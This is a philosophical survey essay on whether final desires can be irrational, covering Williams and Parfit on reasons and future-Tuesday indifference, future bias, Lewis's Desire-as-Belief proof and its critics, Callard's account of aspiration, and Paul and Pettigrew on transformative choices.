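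His other main example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a story by Henry James. All Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army too, but he hates everything about military life. Suppose his family knows that no amount of sound deliberation, starting from what he cares about, would lead him to enlist. If they still say there is a reason for him to join, they must be claiming that he has an *external* reason, which would not depend on his motives.

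Williams argues that such claims are false or confused. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, then it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason. An external reason is supposed to hold whether or not Owen cares about it, so it can't explain his enlisting unless he comes to believe he has it and the belief moves him. A stirring speech at dinner might bring that about, but the family has to show that he would be moved if he reasoned correctly. If correct reasoning from his existing motives could move him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, Williams does not see what Owen's reasoning could start from.

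Parfit rejects this picture. In the 1995 interview, he denies that believing one has a reason must bring any motivation with it. He borrows Korsgaard's example of someone too depressed to care about anything, who could still believe that she has a reason to act because she will regret it later if she doesn't. When such beliefs do move people, he suggests, it may be because most people have a standing desire to do what they believe they have reason to do. Williams had considered that reply and thought it only postponed the question of what Owen would be believing. Parfit thinks there can be plain truths about what people have reason to want. He adds that anyone who finds such truths too strange to accept should have the same trouble with reasons for belief. This is a good point, since white flakes on a colleague's coat are a reason to believe that it is snowing, even for someone who would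 rather not know.

On Williams's view, a critic can tell the man with the petrol that he is making a mistake, and he will probably be grateful. Owen's family can call him selfish or inconsiderate, or say things would be nicer if he wanted to join the army. They can also hope he cares about the family's honour more than he admits, which would be an optimistic guess about his internal reasons. But if they give up that hope and still call him irrational, Williams says the accusation is "bluff."

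A critic could ask Parfit's man to remember last Tuesday, when he was in pain and minded it a great deal, or to picture next Tuesday hour by hour. If this made him care, he had an internal reason all along to choose pain on Wednesday instead. But Parfit stipulates that the indifference is a bare fact about him. If nothing he cares about could lead him out of it, a critic who accepts Williams's view can still call him reckless with his own future but cannot say he is overlooking a reason.

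### Wants he does not have yet

When Tuesday comes, however, the man will have a strong motive to stop the pain, at least on the reading that fits Parfit's description. David Sobel, a critic of direction of fit, thinks this gives him a reason, even on Monday, to prevent it. Sobel is a subjectivist, meaning he traces all reasons to what people desire or care about. He proposes that someone who will later have a reason to get something already has a reason to help bring it about. A subjectivist could then agree with Parfit that the man is choosing badly.

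Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that Sobel assumes what he needs to prove. Sobel defends his principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether concerns they don't have yet should count now. The man on Tuesday will be the same person, but Shemmer points out that my birthday in ten years will also be mine, and I needn't celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines someone who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract him now, and it is hard to believe that he must start helping his future self get rich now.

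Parfit accepts something similar about values. He discusses Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to care about status and security in twenty years. If the young man now thinks those later values worthless, Parfit says, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present values. Parfit compares this to belief, since people can't help treating as true what they now believe to be true. He treats Tuesday's pain differently. The man's dislike of the pain on Tuesday is not an ideal that he rejects on Monday, and Parfit thinks that the pain's being much worse is itself a reason to avoid it.

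### Pain that is already over

Nobody is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but nearly everyone has another preference that depends on when a pain occurs. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember the previous day. He is there for an operation that surgeons perform without anaesthetic before giving the patient a drug to forget it. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, and goes to find out which. He very much hopes that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday.

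Most people would hope for the same, although it means nine more hours of pain in their lives. Philosophers call this preference future bias. Most of them consider it rational, and some think a person who lacked it would be making a mistake. Yet if timing alone is no reason to prefer a worse pain, the patient seems to be in the same position as the man who chooses Tuesday. The fact that nobody can change the past doesn't seem enough to justify caring less about it, since someone who is certain to be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, and would still much rather it were already over. Parfit said in 1995 that the bias might seem justified if time really passes, so that being present is an objective feature of events. He was inclined to think that time does not pass, and he doubted that the bias would be justified even if it did.

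Dougherty (2015) argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that future bias leads people to act irrationally when they weigh pleasure and pain against other goods. His character Victoria cares one-fifth as much about past pleasures and pains as about future ones. On Friday she must choose between sunbathing and mowing the lawn during a free hour on Saturday. A neat lawn is worth 15 units of utility to her (utility is a number for how much she wants something), the pain of mowing is worth −10, and the pleasure of sunbathing is worth 10. Once the hour is over, the pleasure or pain matters one-fifth as much to her, but the neat lawn keeps its full value.

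| | Mowing | Sunbathing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hour | 15 − 10 = 5 | 10 |
| After the hour | 15 − 2 = 13 | 2 |

So she chooses to sunbathe and then wishes she hadn't, although she has learned nothing new about lawns or sunshine. In a second example, Victoria decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a fair contribution. After working them, she reflects that five hours of past pain now count for her as only one hour of future pain. She concludes that she has done only a fifth of what she meant to do, and she ends up working a very long shift.

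The second example is less convincing than the table. Victoria could decide in advance to do five hours, regardless of when she will look back on them, and keep her future bias. A related argument has a similar weakness. According to *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, someone who is both future-biased and strongly averse to risk can face a series of choices that guarantees her more pain for no benefit. That is a good reason not to have both attitudes, but it doesn't settle which one she should give up.

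In *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, Callie Phillips (2021) thinks both sides are wrong, because future bias is neither rational nor irrational. She holds that a preference can be rationally assessed only if we could in principle think about both options and work out from that how much each is worth to us. For example, someone may tick a box to say that she would rather sit on a round square than stand on a round triangle. But if she can't represent either option in her mind, it makes no sense to call her preference rational or irrational.

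For pleasures and pains, Phillips adds that a person must be able to represent each experience "from the inside", including everything relevant to the preference. She argues that future-biased preferences, as philosophers usually define them, do not meet conditions of this kind. The difficulty may be that I can imagine what an hour of surgery would feel like, but it is not obvious what I could add to that feeling to represent the hour as already over.

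If she is right, people who think it irrational to care less about the distant future no longer have to explain why future bias is any better. But the patient's relief at hearing that he has had the ten-hour operation would then be neither reasonable nor unreasonable, which is hard to accept. As alternatives, Phillips suggests dropping one of her assumptions or finding a different account of what future bias is. Her argument probably doesn't exempt Parfit's man from rational criticism. She thinks we can understand the bias towards the near through people's choices, without the conditions on representation, and his indifference to future Tuesdays also shows up in his choices.

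### How far intuition can settle it

Street has to accept that someone could choose agony over mild pain, for nobody's benefit, without making any mistake. Critics often add the case of a perfectly coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun. Her view implies that he has a reason to torture them, although the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. Parfit has to accept that there are truths about reasons that may leave a clear-headed person entirely unmoved. If the man asks why it shouldn't matter that the agony will be on a Tuesday, Parfit can say little more than that the day gives him no reason to choose it.

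On first hearing the story, most people agree with Parfit that the man is irrational. But this reaction is strongest to the version in which he will be desperate for the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, and there people may be reacting to his conflict with himself. The reaction weakens when Street removes the conflict. It returns with Chappell's machine, but so does the man's desperation for the pain to stop, since he thinks it is Wednesday. Chappell can fairly say that this desperation depends on a false belief about the date, but readers may still be responding to it. So none of the three versions cleanly tests whether a final preference can be irrational in itself.

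The hospital case poses a different problem, because most people find it intuitive to prefer the worse pain. Dougherty admits that someone may reasonably be surer that future bias is rational than she is of any premise in an argument against it. He hopes that several arguments together will gradually reduce her confidence. *Thank Goodness that Argument is Over* draws on psychology and evolutionary theory to explain why people care more about the future than the past. If people would have this bias whether or not it was justified, the fact that they find it reasonable is weak evidence that it is. But evolution presumably also explains why people dread pain on every day of the week, so the same argument may weaken the intuition that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

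Parfit doubted that future bias is justified, so he was willing to go against a very strong intuition about pain. He would then need to explain why the intuition about Tuesdays deserves more trust. He could answer that it fits the general principle that the mere timing of a pain is no reason to prefer it. But this principle gets much of its support from cases like the Tuesday one, and the hospital case counts against it.

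## David Lewis's proof against treating desires as beliefs

Parfit and his critics relied on intuitions about strange preferences. The American philosopher David Lewis tried to settle part of the dispute with a proof against one form of the idea that desires are beliefs. He argued that even a perfectly rational person's desires could not always match her beliefs about what is good.

Lewis's 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*, which shares its title with Gregory's later book, begins with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and co-operative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this appointment would be good, all things considered. Lewis's opponent concludes that a belief about what is good has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also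 wanted to hire the best candidate. This desire was "cold", without the enthusiasm you feel about Neiss, but cold desires can also move people to act.

The opponent could answer that this cold desire is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis stated that answer precisely as the Desire-as-Belief thesis, which holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If you are 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good, your desire for it should have a strength of 0.7.

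### How the proof measures desire

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns two numbers to any statement about how things might be. These are a person's credence that the statement is true and its desirability, or how much she would welcome its being true. A statement's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given that the statement is true.

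The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a rainy day that you might spend at the beach or at home. Suppose the desirability of rain is 0.1 if you go to the beach and 0.6 if you stay at home, and that when it rains you are three times as likely to stay at home as to go to the beach. Then the desirability of rain is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.475, a calculation that doesn't involve dry days.

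Write C for credence and V for desirability. If A can come true in the ways A₁, A₂ and so on, then:

V(A) = V(A₁) × C(A₁ given A) + V(A₂) × C(A₂ given A) + …

Lewis wrote Å, pronounced "A halo", for the claim that A is good. The thesis is then V(A) = C(Å). Since credences run from 0 to 1, desirabilities must too. That is partly a convention, because a person's preferences do not fix a unique pair of C and V. Lewis also began with the simplest case, in which things are either good or not good.

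### The two equations

Lewis gave his simpler proof in 1996, in *Desire as belief II*. Let A be the statement that Meane gets the job, and suppose you have voted but have not heard the result.

The thesis should hold whatever a rational person learns, so it should still hold after you learn that Meane got the job. Your credence in Å will then equal your current credence in Å given A, and the desirability of A should equal that new credence.

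Lewis also assumed that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance. The averaging rule seems to support it, because V(A) already depended only on cases in which Meane gets the job. Finding out that Meane did get it eliminates the other cases without altering the proportions among these. So the desirability of A must have been equal to C(Å given A) all along. Since the thesis also makes it equal to C(Å), there are two equations:

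V(A) = C(Å given A)

C(Å given A) = C(Å)

The second equation implies that news of Meane's appointment is no evidence about whether the appointment is good. That is already hard to believe, because if the rest of the department has sound judgement, its choice of Meane is a reason to think the appointment is good. You might be 50% sure now that the appointment would be good, and 80% sure if you heard that your colleagues had made it. The thesis would set the strength of your desire at 0.5, but the first equation would set it at 0.8.

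Even if your credences satisfy the second equation today, new evidence can make them violate it. This answers a defender who says that a rational person's credences would never violate it. Suppose you divide your credence among four cases as in the "before" column below, and that Meane's getting the job has value 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Then C(Å) is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and V(A) is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, as the thesis requires.

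Now a colleague whose judgement you trust completely tells you, "If Meane hasn't got the job, that's a pity." Her remark rules out the case in which Meane doesn't get the job and getting it would not have been good. Your credences in the other three cases must now add up to 1, so you divide each by 0.8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
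| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Credence that A is good, C(Å)** | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| **Desirability of A, V(A)** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Your credence that the appointment would be good has risen to 0.625. But the two cases in which Meane gets the job are still equally likely, so the desirability of the appointment is still 0.5 and the thesis fails. The only exceptions are trivial, such as when you had already ruled out one of the four cases. Lewis concluded that a defender has to give up either the thesis or Bayesian updating, and he thought it should be the thesis.

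Lewis's 1988 proof, which he later called "needlessly complicated", used evidence that leaves you uncertain. Suppose you half-hear a conversation that raises your credence in the first case from 0.3 to 0.65 and shrinks the other three in proportion, to 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. Your credence that the appointment would be good, C(Å), is now 0.75, but its desirability, V(A), is 0.65 / 0.8, or about 0.81. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain why the two can't stay equal. As your credence in the first case rises, C(Å) moves along a straight line, while V(A) generally follows a curve because it is a fraction whose top and bottom both change.

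### What kind of evidence breaks the match

Your colleague's remark mixed a fact about the appointment with a value judgement. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis can still hold if people keep the two separate. In their model, every possibility has a factual part and an evaluative part, and a person's credence in the possibility is the product of her credences in the two parts. Your original credences fit this model: you were 60% sure that Meane would get the job and 50% sure that it would be good, and your credence in both together was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

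Suppose you hear only that several of Neiss's supporters missed the meeting, which makes you 90% sure that Meane got the job. The four credences become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. C(Å) and V(A) are both still 0.5.

Bradley and List accept that people cannot always separate facts from values so neatly. For example, evidence that Meane is a brilliant philosopher makes the appointment both more likely and better. In such cases, they think, it is unsurprising that learning A may change how much someone wants A, so Invariance loses its appeal. They agree with Lewis that nobody can consistently accept the thesis, Invariance and correlations between A and Å together, but they think it implausible that anyone would want to.

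Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, also suspects that the weak point is the kind of learning the proof requires. Even if people should update by Bayes' rule, it doesn't follow that they can coherently learn just any statement and nothing else. That is fair in general, but your colleague's remark seems easy to understand and believe. A defender of this objection would have to explain why a rational person couldn't take her word for it and leave everything else as it was.

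### Desire as expected goodness

The first of Lewis's two equations still held after the remark, because your credence that the appointment is good, given that Meane gets the job, and the appointment's desirability were both still 0.5. In 1989, the philosopher Huw Price proposed that Lewis's opponents adopt this equation instead of the original thesis.

According to Campbell's (2017) reconstruction in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Lewis thought that Price's proposal amounted to the view that all rational people's desires aim at the same objective good. On this view, two rational people who started with the same credences and saw the same evidence would have to want the same things. Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity. He thought it was the wrong form of opposition to Hume, but did not try to refute it.

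Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, rejects the premise that the strength of a desire should match a credence. He thinks a rational person desires A to the extent of its *expected* goodness. She multiplies each degree of goodness the world might have by her credence in that degree given A, and adds up the results. This avoids the contradiction because every credence in the sum is already conditional on A.

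*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) gives an example that shows why degrees of goodness matter. You are sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only her. On the original thesis, the desirability of saving both can't be more than 1, so the desirability of saving only Ann can't be much more than 0.5. You would then have to be about as unsure that saving Ann would be good as you are that a coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, you could be no surer that saving any one of them would be good than that a die will land on six.

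On Broome's account, you can be certain that saving Ann is good to degree 10 and that saving both is good to degree 20. You then want the second twice as much without being any surer that it is good.

Broome thinks both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept his thesis, though they would still disagree about what makes a world good. Hume's followers must say that it is ultimately people's desires. So the thesis is a poor guide to whether final values can be mistaken. Williams adds that it ties desire to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Lewis's opponents might want more, such as a direct link between wanting to give some money to charity and believing that this particular gift would be good.

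Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, argues that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. This result need not count against the thesis more than against the other conditions. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule, provided we can sort possible worlds by how good they are and use their degrees of goodness as their desirabilities.

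### A different decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis's opponents could reject the averaging rule because it measures how good it would be to *learn* that something is true. Causal decision theory instead measures how good an action's effects would be, and the two measures can differ.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An excellent predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a second box, which contains a small sum. Learning that you had taken only the closed box would be very good news, since the million is probably inside. But your choice can't affect what is already in the closed box, and taking both boxes gets you the small sum as well. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both.

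Lewis agreed about what to choose, but still thought the news-based measure was right for desirability. Byrne and Hájek object to separating what people should desire from what they should choose. If the causal measure also applies to desire, Invariance fails. Before you choose, you may think there is a fair chance the closed box is full. Once you learn that you are taking both boxes, you can be nearly certain it is empty, so taking both looks much less valuable than before.

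Williams doubts that this helps, because he shows that on two standard versions of causal decision theory, Lewis's contradiction returns for people who know the relevant chances or know how outcomes depend on what they do. One version avoids the contradiction, but Williams thinks it gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets for tossing a fair coin a billion times, but you go to hell if every toss lands heads. If you refuse, you get one sweet. According to some theories of what would happen if something were the case, including Lewis's, it is simply true that the coin would not land heads every time. On this version, hell then gets no weight, and you should play. The risk here is tiny, but Williams mentions related cases in which this version ignores an outcome that is more likely than not.

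Byrne and Hájek suggest that Lewis's opponents could also claim either that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised people or that decision theory can't express what they mean. Real people don't have credences accurate to three decimal places, and a small mismatch between C(Å) and V(A) would hardly matter. But Hájek and Pettit note that the gap can be large, so it isn't enough to say that the two should be roughly equal.

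### Whether learning something changes its desirability

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance even within Jeffrey's theory. It can never be news that either it will rain or it won't, so Jeffrey gives that statement a fixed, neutral desirability, usually 0. The same goes for anything else that is bound to be true, such as that a patient will either survive an operation or not. By the averaging rule:

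0 = V(survives) × C(survives) + V(dies) × C(dies)

Suppose the patient is 90% sure that she will survive. If the desirability of surviving is 10, that of dying must be −90. When a surgeon's reassurance makes her 99% sure, the desirabilities might become 1 and −99. She still prefers surviving by 100 units, but she would be less excited to hear that she will survive. If she became certain that she would, the desirability of surviving would fall to 0. On this way of measuring desire, learning that something is true changes its desirability unless it was already neutral.

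Lewis argued for Invariance by pointing out that a complete description of a possibility includes what is good in it. He imagined a possibility in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. Lewis said he would have to value this possibility highly, although he was sure that pain is not in fact good. If each complete possibility has a built-in value, learning A can't change it.

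Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would also have to include how good it is that pain is good, and so on, until it included a claim about its own goodness. They see no reason why Lewis's opponents should believe that such descriptions exist. Still, Lewis is not the only one committed to Invariance. According to Stefánsson in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey accepts a thesis in his own book that implies it.

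The strength of this reply depends on what V is supposed to measure. A mother who knows that her daughter is safe is no longer waiting for news, but she cares as much as ever about her daughter's safety. If V is meant to represent what people care about, it seems better to keep the value of the daughter's safety fixed and let the neutral point move, which makes Invariance look reasonable again. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this option but do not pursue it.

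Dropping Invariance doesn't save the original thesis, because the case of Ann and Bob counts against it with or without Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version of Broome's thesis. They notice that this version seems to bring Invariance back, because learning A can't change credences that are already conditional on A. They answer that the meaning of "good to degree 10" changes with the person's attitudes. The patient's survival counted as good to degree 10 before the surgeon spoke and to degree 1 afterwards. They think someone who believes in objective goodness can accept this, because only the numbers change and surviving is still better than dying.

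### Whether "good" keeps its meaning

Hájek and Pettit had already used a similar idea against Lewis's proof. They accept that the proof refutes the thesis as he stated it, where Å is the same claim for everyone, whatever they believe or want. But some philosophers have held that "Meane's appointment would be good" means "I approve of Meane's appointment". If so, its meaning depends on who says it, and may change when the speaker's attitudes change. After your colleague's remark, you are 62.5% sure that the appointment would be good in the sense you used to give the word. You may be only 50% sure that it would be good in the sense you give the word now, which would match your desire.

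Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because if we can choose a new claim each time, we can nearly always find one that the person believes to the right degree. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established ethical theories determine which claim to use. On one of them, the right action for a person is the one with the best expected results according to her own credences. A change in those credences therefore changes what it takes for an action to be right for her.

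This reply is a problem if people are supposed to be able to discover that their values were mistaken. If you say that the appointment is good and I say that it isn't, we may both be truthfully reporting our own attitudes. Similarly, a woman who changes her mind has not rejected the claim she used to believe. Hájek and Pettit suggest that if people assume they are alike, a difference in approval is a sign that someone's attitude has gone wrong. That gives them something to argue about, but only if they have some idea of what it means for an attitude to go wrong.

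Campbell accepts Invariance, but denies that you could have divided your credence among the four cases in the first place. Let H be the claim that something good happens. It is trivially true that it would be good if something good happened, so by the thesis V(H) = 1. By the same reasoning, V(not H) = 0. The averaging rule then implies that the desirability of things in general, whatever happens, equals C(H). Once you learn A, the desirability of things in general is just the desirability of A. So V(A) = C(H given A), and by the thesis:

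C(Å) = C(H given A)

If Campbell is right, your credence that the appointment is good was your credence that something good would happen *given* that Meane got the job, not your credence in a separate claim that might be true whether or not Meane got it. So ruling out a case in which Meane doesn't get the job could not have raised that credence to 0.625.

Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by assuming something inconsistent with the thesis. But every proof by contradiction relies on premises that its target can't consistently accept, so Lewis's proof should be judged by whether its premises are plausible. Lewis had also argued in earlier work that there is no claim in which a person's credence will always equal a conditional credence of this kind. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could use this to argue that Å does not exist, but notes that the earlier results are controversial.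 One could avoid them by denying that "it would be good if Meane got the job" is an ordinary claim that is true or false. But then believing it would not be an ordinary belief, and the thesis was originally meant to treat desires as ordinary beliefs.

### How much the proof rules out

Hájek and Pettit report that the philosopher Graham Oddie thought Lewis's first proof, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity. Lewis himself said in 1988 that he was defending Hume against only "one sort of opponent".

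Bradley and Stefánsson give a good reason to prefer the narrower reading. The proof doesn't require Å to be about objective goodness, so Å could equally be the claim that A would satisfy your considered desires. Many people who don't believe in objective values want to say that a rational person wants a holiday in Norway exactly as much as she believes it would satisfy her. If the proof works, it refutes this too. But it would be absurd to conclude that there is no fact about whether the holiday would satisfy her, or that she could never discover that she was wrong to want it. So the proof can't show that there are no facts about what is good.

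The proof also allows beliefs about what is good to guide desires in less exact ways. Michael Smith, who defends Hume's theory of motivation, accepts that rationality might require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. The proof assumes that your colleague's remark raises your credence that the appointment would be good, just as white flakes on a coat raise someone's credence that it is snowing. You might come to see that your dislike of Meane was unfair, and lose it for that reason, even if its strength had never matched any of your credences.

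## The student who takes a music class to learn to value music

A person can lose an unfair dislike without trying, and the change is small. Agnes Callard is interested in people who set out to care about something new. Her main example is a student who does not yet care much for classical music but suspects it is worth caring about, and so takes a music appreciation class.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls this student Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without ever seeing the point of music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get out of the class. She may have to do things that someone who already valued music wouldn't need to do, such as forcing herself to sit through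 a symphony, promising herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, or daydreaming about walking into a concert hall and loving what she hears.

Callard calls Jane's project aspiration, the process by which a person works, for reasons, to acquire a new final value. In *Aspiration*, an earlier episode of Minds Almost Meeting, her podcast with Robin Hanson, she distinguishes it from two more familiar projects. One is self-cultivation, which serves a value the person already has, as when a man trains himself to enjoy exercise because it will keep him healthy. The other is ambition, as when a woman spends ten years building a career she already wants. Jane, by contrast, is trying to acquire a new final value. If she can do this rationally, reasons can lead someone to a new final value, which Hume did not allow.

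### Reasons she can grasp only in part

It is hard to say why Jane listens to the symphony her teacher assigned. If she says she is listening because music is valuable in itself, she is pretending to love music already. If she says she is doing it for the grade, she is giving Brad's reason rather than her own. Callard thinks Jane can't just combine the two reasons either, the way someone might go to the shop both for milk and for exercise. Someone with both reasons would already love music, so it would be odd for them to take a beginners' class.

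Callard argues that Jane has a single reason with two sides, which Callard calls a proleptic (or anticipatory) reason. One side appeals to the person Jane is now, who wants a good grade, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become, who loves music. Jane acts on an idea of music's value that she knows is incomplete and perhaps slightly wrong.

Callard (2016) argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that these are not internal reasons, which a person could reach by sound deliberation from motives she already has. Learning to value something in a new way, Callard says, is not a matter of satisfying one's existing values. Suppose Jane mildly enjoys pretty tunes. This gives her a reason to put on a pretty tune, but it is hard to see how it gives her a reason to become someone who prefers a difficult quartet.

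Jane would probably not have troubled Bernard Williams, whose idea of deliberation allowed even for conversion. She already has a relevant motive, because she wants to learn to appreciate music, and the class is a sensible way to do it. Callard can reply that Jane wants this only because she takes music to be worth appreciating, and that she can't discover why it is by thinking, only by listening. But a follower of Williams could say that finding things out is part of deliberating well. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether listening to fifty symphonies is deliberation or training.

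### Whether curiosity is enough

Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He used to detest running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He deliberately tried to enjoy the running itself, and he succeeded. Running became easier, and he noticed things about it that he had missed, such as the pleasure of keeping going in spite of pain. At every stage he had enough reason to go for a run, and he gained more reasons as he went on. He sees no need for a reason based on the runner he would become.

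Katsafanas also points out that reasons often combine without simply adding up. A good tennis player wants opponents who might beat him, and he wants to win. He could make the game harder by putting stones in his socks, or win easily by playing children, but neither would satisfy him because his two wishes modify each other. Nobody thinks this requires a new theory of reasons. Jane can't fully explain herself, but people rarely understand their aims completely. A man arguing with a friend knows that they are arguing about who was at fault, but he may not know that an old resentment keeps him arguing. Jane can at least say that people she respects love music and that she would like to understand why.

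The running example is the least convincing of these. A wish to be outdoors explains why Katsafanas ran, but if he had only wanted fresh air and a clear head, a long walk would have been enough. Jane would not accept a substitute for music, so her curiosity explains the case better. If she wants to know what other people hear in a late Beethoven quartet, only learning to hear it will satisfy her, and she already has that desire. It may be weak enough to need help from chocolate, as many ordinary desires are.

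Wolfson makes a related complaint in his review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*. He thinks Callard's aspirants are strangely joyless, because they respect what they are pursuing but have no desire to pursue it, and that she leaves out people who go deeper into something because it interests them. This seems right about most real students, and Jane is likely to find a passage she wants to hear again a few weeks into the class.

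So proleptic reasons are probably unnecessary, at least for explaining why Jane takes the class. But her curiosity doesn't show that coming to love music would be an improvement. Callard holds that people can aspire only to what is good, because aspiring is a way of learning and there has to be something to learn. In her view, someone who works hard at becoming a gangster is merely ambitious, because a gangster's life has no value of its own for him to discover.

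Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, worries that this moralises the idea of a good. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. We can imagine the band turning up its amplifiers, practising to play faster, and making its songs raunchier. It is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest band, but it would be rash to conclude that Motörhead had nothing to aspire to.

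Thomason also doubts that people can easily tell whether they are aspiring. A woman who wants to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, particularly if she thinks she ought to like it. She may work this out in time. But a would-be gangster could be just as sincere as Jane and try just as hard to appreciate what he admires. If only Jane is aspiring, that is because music is worth valuing and crime isn't. The way she came to love music isn't enough to show this.

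### Choices that change the chooser

Jane can drop the class after two weeks, but the philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices that people can't try out first. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering to make you a vampire. The vampires you have met all recommend it. A friend who has already accepted tells you that drinking blood seemed disgusting to him at first, and that only a vampire can understand what is good about it.

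Paul calls an experience transformative if a person learns from it what something is like, which they could not have known without going through it, and if it also changes their core preferences. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

Standard decision theory tells people to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For each possible outcome of an act, they multiply how likely it is by how much they want it, and then they add up the results:

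EU(act) = P(outcome 1 given the act) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2 given the act) × U(outcome 2) + …

A woman deciding whether to have a child may be unable to fill in the utilities, because she does not know what being a parent would be like for her. Even if she did know, she would have more than one set of utilities to choose from. Suppose they are as follows, and that she is certain how her values would change:

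| | Having a child | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 4 | 6 |
| By the values she would have as a parent | 9 | 3 |

Under the formula, she should stay childless if she uses the first row and have a child if she uses the second. She also can't test her choice by waiting to see how she feels about it, because she will be glad she had the child if she has one, and if she doesn't, her values will stay as they are and she will be glad of that too. By contrast, when Callard goes outside to check for snow, going out doesn't change what counts as snow.

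Most of Paul's critics have focused on whether people can know what an experience will be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman suggests that a woman could learn a lot about being a parent by looking after a much younger sibling, and Krishnamurthy suggests that she could learn from babysitting or raising a cat. Sharadin points out that parents are typically short of sleep and money, and that many people already know what that is like. Kind thinks a person with a good enough imagination could start from the experience of babysitting and gradually build up to imagining parenthood.

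Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough experience of this sort may already know what becoming a parent is like, in which case having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it means fewer people face the problem than it might seem. The problem is still serious for someone deciding whether to have an operation that would give her sight or hearing for the first time, because she has no similar experience to draw on.

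Asking other people helps only up to a point. Suppose half of all mothers say that giving birth was miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refused an epidural say so. As the philosopher Sarah Moss argues, a woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural can't just conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. She may also belong to some other unusual group without knowing it.

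None of these replies deals with the two rows of the table. A woman could know exactly what parenthood would be like and still have to decide which values to judge it by. Callard's account does better here. As Thomason reports it, people who choose to have children have often spent years imagining it and watching other people's children, and they decide partway through a longer change. Such a woman may already care about some of the things she will care about as a parent, so the two rows differ less than they seem to. But this doesn't help someone who expects to love being a parent and doesn't want to be one now.

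### Deciding on behalf of several selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and then wrote a book about choices of this kind. In a summary of his proposal, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he suggests thinking of a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self makes decisions for the whole group. It owes something to the future selves because they will live with the results, and it may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

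Take the numbers in the table again, and suppose for simplicity that the man's past self agreed with his present one. If he gives his future self a weight of w, his past and present selves share the remaining 1 − w. Should he adopt, his future self will have a parent's values and will rate the outcome at 9. Should he not adopt, his values won't change and every self will rate the outcome at 6. So:

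Value of adopting = 4 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 4 + 5w

Value of not adopting = 6

He should adopt if w is greater than 0.4. Pettigrew doesn't think morality or reason fixes the weights exactly. They only require the man to give his future selves some weight, and he may be entitled to favour his present values a little. So it can be rational for him to adopt a child he does not now want, much as a voter can rationally choose against his own narrow interests for the sake of other people.

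This is an attractive way to think about adoption, but the sum makes sense only if one self's 9 and another's 6 are on the same scale. A parent who says that nothing has ever mattered so much to him may be reporting a stronger desire, or he may just have started expressing his feelings more freely.

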